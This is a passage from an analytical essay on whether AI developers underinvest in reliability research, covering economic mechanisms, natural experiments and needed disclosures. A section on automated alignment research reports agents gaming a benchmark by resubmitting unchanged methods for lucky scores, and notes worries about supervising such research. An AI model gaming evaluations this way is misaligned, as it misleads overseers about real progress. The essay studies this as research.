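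Fixed costs make budget shares misleading even when everyone agrees on the definition. Some reliability work costs about the same whatever the size of the developer. Suppose a good set of tests for agents costs $50 million a year to build and maintain. That is 10% of a $500 million research budget. If the developer's budget grows to $5 billion, mostly for larger training runs, the same tests account for only 1%, though they are no worse than before. Larger models may need more testing, so spending on tests might have to grow, but not necessarily tenfold. A smaller rival that still spends $500 million on research would need to devote 10% of its budget to the same tests.

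## Which observations would show a market failure

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, finding that a developer spends $100 million a year on reliability research and $2 billion on capability research wouldn't show that it spends too little on reliability. Reliability research might be so hard that more money would achieve little, or the few good projects might already have funding. Capability work might also be worth more than reliability work to customers and the public, not only to the developer. These explanations all predict low spending and slow progress, just as the market-failure claim does.

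A well-run developer funds each kind of research until the next $10 million would bring in only about $10 million. This holds whichever explanation is right, so the developer's own returns can't tell them apart. What differs is the value of the next $10 million to society:

| | Value to society of the next $10 million of reliability research | Value to society of the next $10 million of capability research | What would help most |
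|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability research is too hard, or good projects have run out | $10 million | $10 million | No change |
| Capability work is worth more | $12 million | $30 million | More capability research |
| All research benefits others equally | $25 million | $25 million | More of both |
| Developers neglect reliability | $40 million | $15 million | More reliability research |

The developer's accounts could look the same in all four cases. Measuring the gap requires comparing the social and private returns on the next dollar of research. Average returns are a poor substitute because early spending can fix the worst problems. A developer's first $100 million of reliability research might prevent $1 billion of losses, while the next $10 million might prevent only $3 million.

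The most direct test is to fund projects that developers have turned down. A public agency could collect such proposals, discard the weak ones and hold a lottery among the rest. Suppose 20 winning projects cost $5 million each, or $100 million in total, and lead to methods that prevent $150 million of losses, while the losing teams produce nothing comparable. The money would have been well spent, which would raise the question of why developers turned the projects down.

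Ordinary grant programmes allow a similar comparison. In a 2017 study of US Department of Energy grants, the economist Sabrina Howell compared companies ranked just above the cut-off with those just below it, and found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital. Reliability research is harder to study this way because a losing team can use a method that a winner publishes, which makes the two groups look more alike.

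### What each mechanism predicts

Each mechanism predicts neglect of a particular kind of work, so the pattern of spending is more informative than the total.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Rival explanation for the same pattern | Data that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillovers | Developers neglect findings that are easy to copy | Those findings aren't worth much | Funding decisions on equally promising projects that differ in how easily rivals could copy them |
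| Third-party harm | Developers neglect failures that hurt outsiders | Those failures are rarer or harder to prevent | Spending before and after a law makes developers pay |
| Quality that buyers can't see | Developers neglect rare or hidden failures | Developers can't measure those failures either | Spending and sales after independent testers publish failure rates |
| Racing | Developers cut testing when a rival is close | Capability research has just become more productive | Testing time when a rival's bad luck changes the lead |
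| Investor horizons | Developers avoid slow projects | Slow projects become obsolete | Funding of equally durable projects that take different amounts of time |
| Lock-in | Developers keep scaling when a known alternative would earn more | Scaling still works best | Choices by newcomers, and by older developers when chips wear out or contracts end |

To test the spillover prediction, outside reviewers could rate 200 project proposals for difficulty and likely benefit without knowing which ones developers had funded. Suppose that, among proposals with the same ratings, developers had funded 60% of those they could keep secret and only 20% of those rivals could copy. Difficulty would be unlikely to explain this gap, unless the reviewers had misjudged it. But the gap might also arise because developers leave copyable work to universities that already do it well.

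Universities could serve as a rough comparison group, since they don't sell models. Strauss and colleagues found slightly less attention to high-risk topics in company papers than in university papers. But university research is a weak guide to what society needs, because academics follow their own fashions and lack the companies' records of how models fail in use.

A method for proving that failures are rare is easy to copy, slow to develop and hard for buyers to appreciate, and any of these could explain why developers neglect it. Researchers would learn more by comparing projects that differ in only some of these ways. For example, a tool that stops one developer's agent from making rare deletions is hard for rivals to copy, but few buyers would notice its effect. A public test for botched refunds is easy to copy, but customers see the failures it measures. If developers funded the public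 test and neglected the tool, hidden quality would be a better explanation than spillovers.

Testers could also run an experiment on reliability that buyers can't observe. They would measure rare failures on many kinds of task but publish the results for only half of those kinds, chosen at random. If developers then improved faster on the published half, buyers' ignorance had probably been slowing progress. The testers would need new tasks for each measurement, since developers might otherwise learn only to pass the test.

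### Natural experiments

Economists can't randomly assign laws or competitors to developers, so they look for natural experiments, which are events that change some companies' incentives for reasons unrelated to those companies' research.

New audit and liability laws offer a promising test because some apply only to developers above a certain size. California's law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so economists would ideally compare developers just above that line with those just below it. But Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to The Indian Express, and a start-up earning $400 million a year is a poor comparison. Small developers might also limit their growth to stay exempt, or follow the rules early because they expect to be covered soon.

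A law can even improve average reliability without causing any research. Tsoy warns that strict regulation could lead a model provider to leave the market. If the least careful provider left, the industry would look more reliable on average.

Industry profits are another test of a law's effect. In Tsoy's model, when a provider invests less than is best for the industry, making it invest more can raise the industry's total profit. If a minimum requirement raised total profit in practice, that would be good evidence of earlier underinvestment. A fall in profit would not prove the opposite, because the gains might have gone to consumers or outsiders. The effect would also be hard to detect in such a fast-growing industry. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

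Stock-market listings could show whether public shareholders make developers less patient. But companies choose when to list, and they raise cash at the same time, which makes long projects easier to fund. They also start publishing detailed accounts only around the listing, so outsiders have little earlier data for comparison. New shareholders may also have little influence at Anthropic. Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that the founders will largely keep control through a special class of share, and that together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic's research doesn't change after the listing, that may only reflect the founders' continued control.

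Serious incidents can quickly change incentives. If OpenAI spent much more on containing its agents after they broke into Hugging Face, that would not by itself show that it had spent too little before, because the increase could be a sensible response to what it learned about the danger. Other developers read the same news, so they can't serve as an unaffected comparison group.

Chance can make a response look more effective than it was. Suppose ten developers each average two serious failures a year, and one happens to have six one year. It will probably have about two the next year whatever it does, so even a useless reform would seem to have worked. It would be more informative to compare incidents of similar size that hurt different people. If developers did much more research after failures that hurt customers than after failures that hurt outsiders, this would support the argument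 about third-party harm.

Researchers could use changes in a developer's lead to test the effect of racing. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, for example, suddenly reduced OpenAI's lead in reasoning models. If OpenAI had then shortened its testing, competitive pressure would be one explanation. But a rival's success also shows what is possible and can make capability research more productive, so moving researchers to capability work might benefit society as well as the developer. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a developer may be ahead because it spent less on reliability.

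A fire at a chip factory that delayed one developer's data centre would be a better test, because the developer would lose ground to its rivals without the rivals learning anything about AI. Company statements can't replace such a test. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. That claim is evidence that Anthropic feels competitive pressure, but not that it tests its models less when a rival catches up.

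### A difference-in-differences example

Economists often study a new law by comparing the change among companies it covers with the change among companies it doesn't. This method is called difference-in-differences. These invented figures show the share of research computing that developers devote to reliability:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 4% | 7% | +3 points |
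| Other developers | 4% | 5% | +1 point |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | +2 points |

The one-point rise among other developers represents what would have happened anyway, perhaps because customers became more demanding. The estimate is right only if the covered developers' share would also have risen by one point without the law. Figures from earlier years can help check this. If the covered developers' share had already been growing one point faster than the others' over each comparable period, the law's effect would be only about one point.

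With so few frontier developers, an apparent effect of the law could be due to chance. Suppose the law covers three developers out of six, and those three show the three largest increases. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so this would happen one time in 20 even if the law had no effect. With four covered out of eight, the chance would be one in 70.

The share would also rise if a developer cancelled a large training run and did no extra reliability research, so economists would need the amounts as well as the shares.

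A reliable estimate of two percentage points would show that developers respond to the law, but not that they spent too little before it. If the covered developers use $5 billion of research computing a year, two points is $100 million. Spending that much might prevent $400 million of losses, or it might prevent $40 million and leave society worse off. And if the developers gained $150 million from the work, bad management would be a better explanation than market failure for why they hadn't already done it.

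Losses from failures can be compared in the same way, but spillovers make the comparison understate the law's benefit, and larger spillovers make the error larger. Suppose covered developers' failures cost $900 million before the law and $600 million afterwards, while other developers' losses fall from $900 million to $800 million. The estimated benefit is the difference between the two declines, $200 million. But if the other developers improved only by copying methods that covered developers invented and published because of the law, the true benefit is the sum of the declines, $400 million.

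### Automated researchers

The main rival explanation for slow progress is that reliability research is hard, and AI agents may soon make some of it much easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models. Most involve misbehaviour such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks, but two are close to everyday reliability: making claims that a source doesn't support, and answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty.

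Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents then saw each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, math skills or ability to follow instructions.

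Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, the method has closed half the gap. They averaged results across benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets 30%, while an ordinary average would give it 50%.

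Anthropic, where two of the three researchers were based, reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly carried over to longer simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

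The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could report the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of the best scores would have been due to luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an earlier project in which agents also outperformed people, on the problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

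An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each would add about $225 if a chip cost $3 an hour to rent. These figures leave out the cost of testing the methods, building the benchmarks and setting up the experiment.

At such prices, difficulty can't be the main reason that small models still have these faults, but their developers may have had little to gain from correcting them. The evidence on a commercial model points the other way. Chen and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the gap using around 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's released version had already closed 72%. On these ten faults, at least, Anthropic had already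 made the cheap improvements of this kind, though it might have made them for less money.

### What cheaper research would do to the gap

Cheaper research should reduce the net gains that society misses. For example, seven possible projects might have total benefits of $30, $40, $100, $250, $300, $400 and $500 million, with the developer capturing about 43% of each benefit, as in the verification example.

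| Cost of each project | Projects worth funding | Projects the developer funds | Net gain society misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 4 | 1 | $350 million |
| $20 million | 7 | 5 | $30 million |

The developer still rejects two worthwhile projects after the cost falls, but both are small. Agents would also ease the shortage of researchers, so public money would raise wages less. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

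The gap may shrink much less for the research that developers are most likely to neglect. The agents succeeded because they could test an idea in half an hour against an existing benchmark, but no benchmark exists for faults that nobody has noticed yet. Even if using an AI system to devise a test method is inexpensive, a tester needs about 300,000 runs without a bad deletion to show with 95% confidence that an agent makes one less than once in 100,000 tasks.

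Cheap agents speed up capability research too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. If a training run that would have earned a developer $60 million can now earn $200 million with the same chips, a reliability project has to earn more to justify using those chips. The developer could therefore still choose capability work over reliability research, even if reliability research costs fewer dollars than before.

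More research output also needs more checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some alignment tasks are so hard to supervise that people and agents could miss systematic errors and become wrongly confident in the results. Even with clear benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Methods for checking automated research would benefit every developer, so the market might undersupply them just as they became more valuable.

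How developers use cheap agents could therefore help test for a market failure. If they apply agents to faults that customers notice but not to equally cheap work that mainly helps others, cost isn't what prevents the second kind of work. Anthropic released the software for its automated researchers so that others could use it, which complicates the test by showing that spillovers don't deter all such work.

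### What surveys of researchers can add

Researchers often know of promising projects that have no funding. IAPS asked experts to rate 105 research areas from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The second rating is close to an estimate of the return on the next dollar.

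Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and most areas received few ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, forecasting how new abilities emerge as models grow, and all gave it a perfect score. The result for evaluation methods is better supported and more relevant to reliability. At least 14 experts rated that area, giving it averages of 4.1 for importance and 4.2 for progress, with unusually little disagreement.

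Other answers support the view that the research is hard. Experts rated access control, which limits what people and programs can do with a model, at 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for progress. IAPS concludes that such areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. A private company or a government might reasonably reject a $10 million project of this kind.

IAPS also identifies a possible conflict of interest. Developers may prefer to understate their models' abilities to meet regulatory standards, which would give them less reason to develop ways of finding hidden abilities. Sixteen experts rated this research area above 4 on both questions. IAPS notes that companies do some of this research, so the survey shows only that experts want more of it.

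None of these ratings measures social return. An expert can expect $10 million to produce "significant" progress even if that progress would be worth only $5 million. The survey defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, so it provides little evidence about everyday errors. Experts may also favour their own fields, and IAPS couldn't check this because the answers were anonymous.

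Broader surveys show widespread support for more safety research but are less useful for measuring the gap. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the figure was about 70%, according to DailyAI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers have suggested AI Impacts' funding influenced how it framed questions about human extinction. A more basic problem is that people can want more safety research without saying what they would give up for it.

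*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths, on the current course. They put only five above that level if people adopted reasonable and cost-effective measures. The experts evidently believe that worthwhile measures are going unused. But such measures can include laws and safeguards as well as research, and the answers are opinions about catastrophes rather than measured returns.

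A better survey would ask about specific projects and who would gain from them. Suppose experts expect a $10 million project to prevent $30 million of losses, but the developer refuses to fund it. If the developer would gain only $6 million, its refusal would be consistent with a market failure. If it would gain $15 million, it has either made a mistake or knows something the experts don't. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) took a step in this direction by having experts rank priorities for cost-effectiveness separately from importance.

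The survey should also cover what stops the work. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics how useful they considered research on human subjects, how often they did it, and what barriers they faced. A similar survey of developers' staff could show whether the obstacle is a lack of chips, a lack of ideas, or a manager's fear of helping rivals. Developers' employees already help set shared priorities for safety research, as some did for the 2026 Singapore Consensus. If they privately rated a project highly and their employer rejected it because others would benefit, that would be much better evidence of a market failure than a general wish for more safety.

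### Results that would refute the claim

The claim has to risk being wrong. If critics treat low spending as proof of neglect and high spending as public relations, no evidence can count against them. Several results should change their minds:

- A large, fair sample of reliability projects that developers rejected costs more than it yields. If 40 such projects cost $200 million and produce benefits of $120 million, including those to rivals and outsiders, the developers were right to reject them as a group.
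- Developers fund easily copied projects as often as equally promising projects that they can keep secret. This would refute the argument from spillovers, but not the one from third-party harm.
- Developers face the full cost of harm to outsiders, have the money to pay it, and still find no worthwhile research to add. Ignored harm would then not have been what held spending down.
- Testing and reliability spending stay the same when outside events shrink a developer's lead. A race would then have little effect on them.
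- The next dollar of capability research is worth at least as much to society as the next dollar of reliability research. Developers might still do too little of both, but they wouldn't be favouring capability too heavily.

A test that finds no effect refutes a mechanism only if it is precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter. With six developers and one year of data, economists could easily miss an effect worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

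### The minimum disclosures

Most of these tests need records that only developers have. At a minimum, each developer would have to disclose:

- the computing power, staff time and money it devotes to research every quarter, with reliability, capability and dual-purpose work listed separately under a common definition;
- the reliability projects it considered, with their expected costs and benefits, how easily rivals could copy the results, and the reasons for accepting or rejecting each one;
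- the results of repeated tests on a fixed range of tasks for every major model, including failed runs;
- serious incidents, with an estimate of the losses and who bore them;
- the dates when it finished training each model, began and ended testing, and released it;
- how many customers left or reduced their spending after a failure.

Companies already collect some of the relevant data. Anthropic's prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the same group of customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. The figure includes customers who left, but it doesn't show whether customers who experienced more failures were more likely to leave.

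Publishing the project records in full would reveal trade secrets, so independent auditors could examine them in confidence and publish only totals. Developers also fear lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to logs from deployed models, and think companies that share these logs will probably need legal protection.

The records must also cover several years before a new law or other event, to provide a baseline for comparison. A developer that starts keeping them only when New York's law takes effect in January 2027 will have no baseline for that law.
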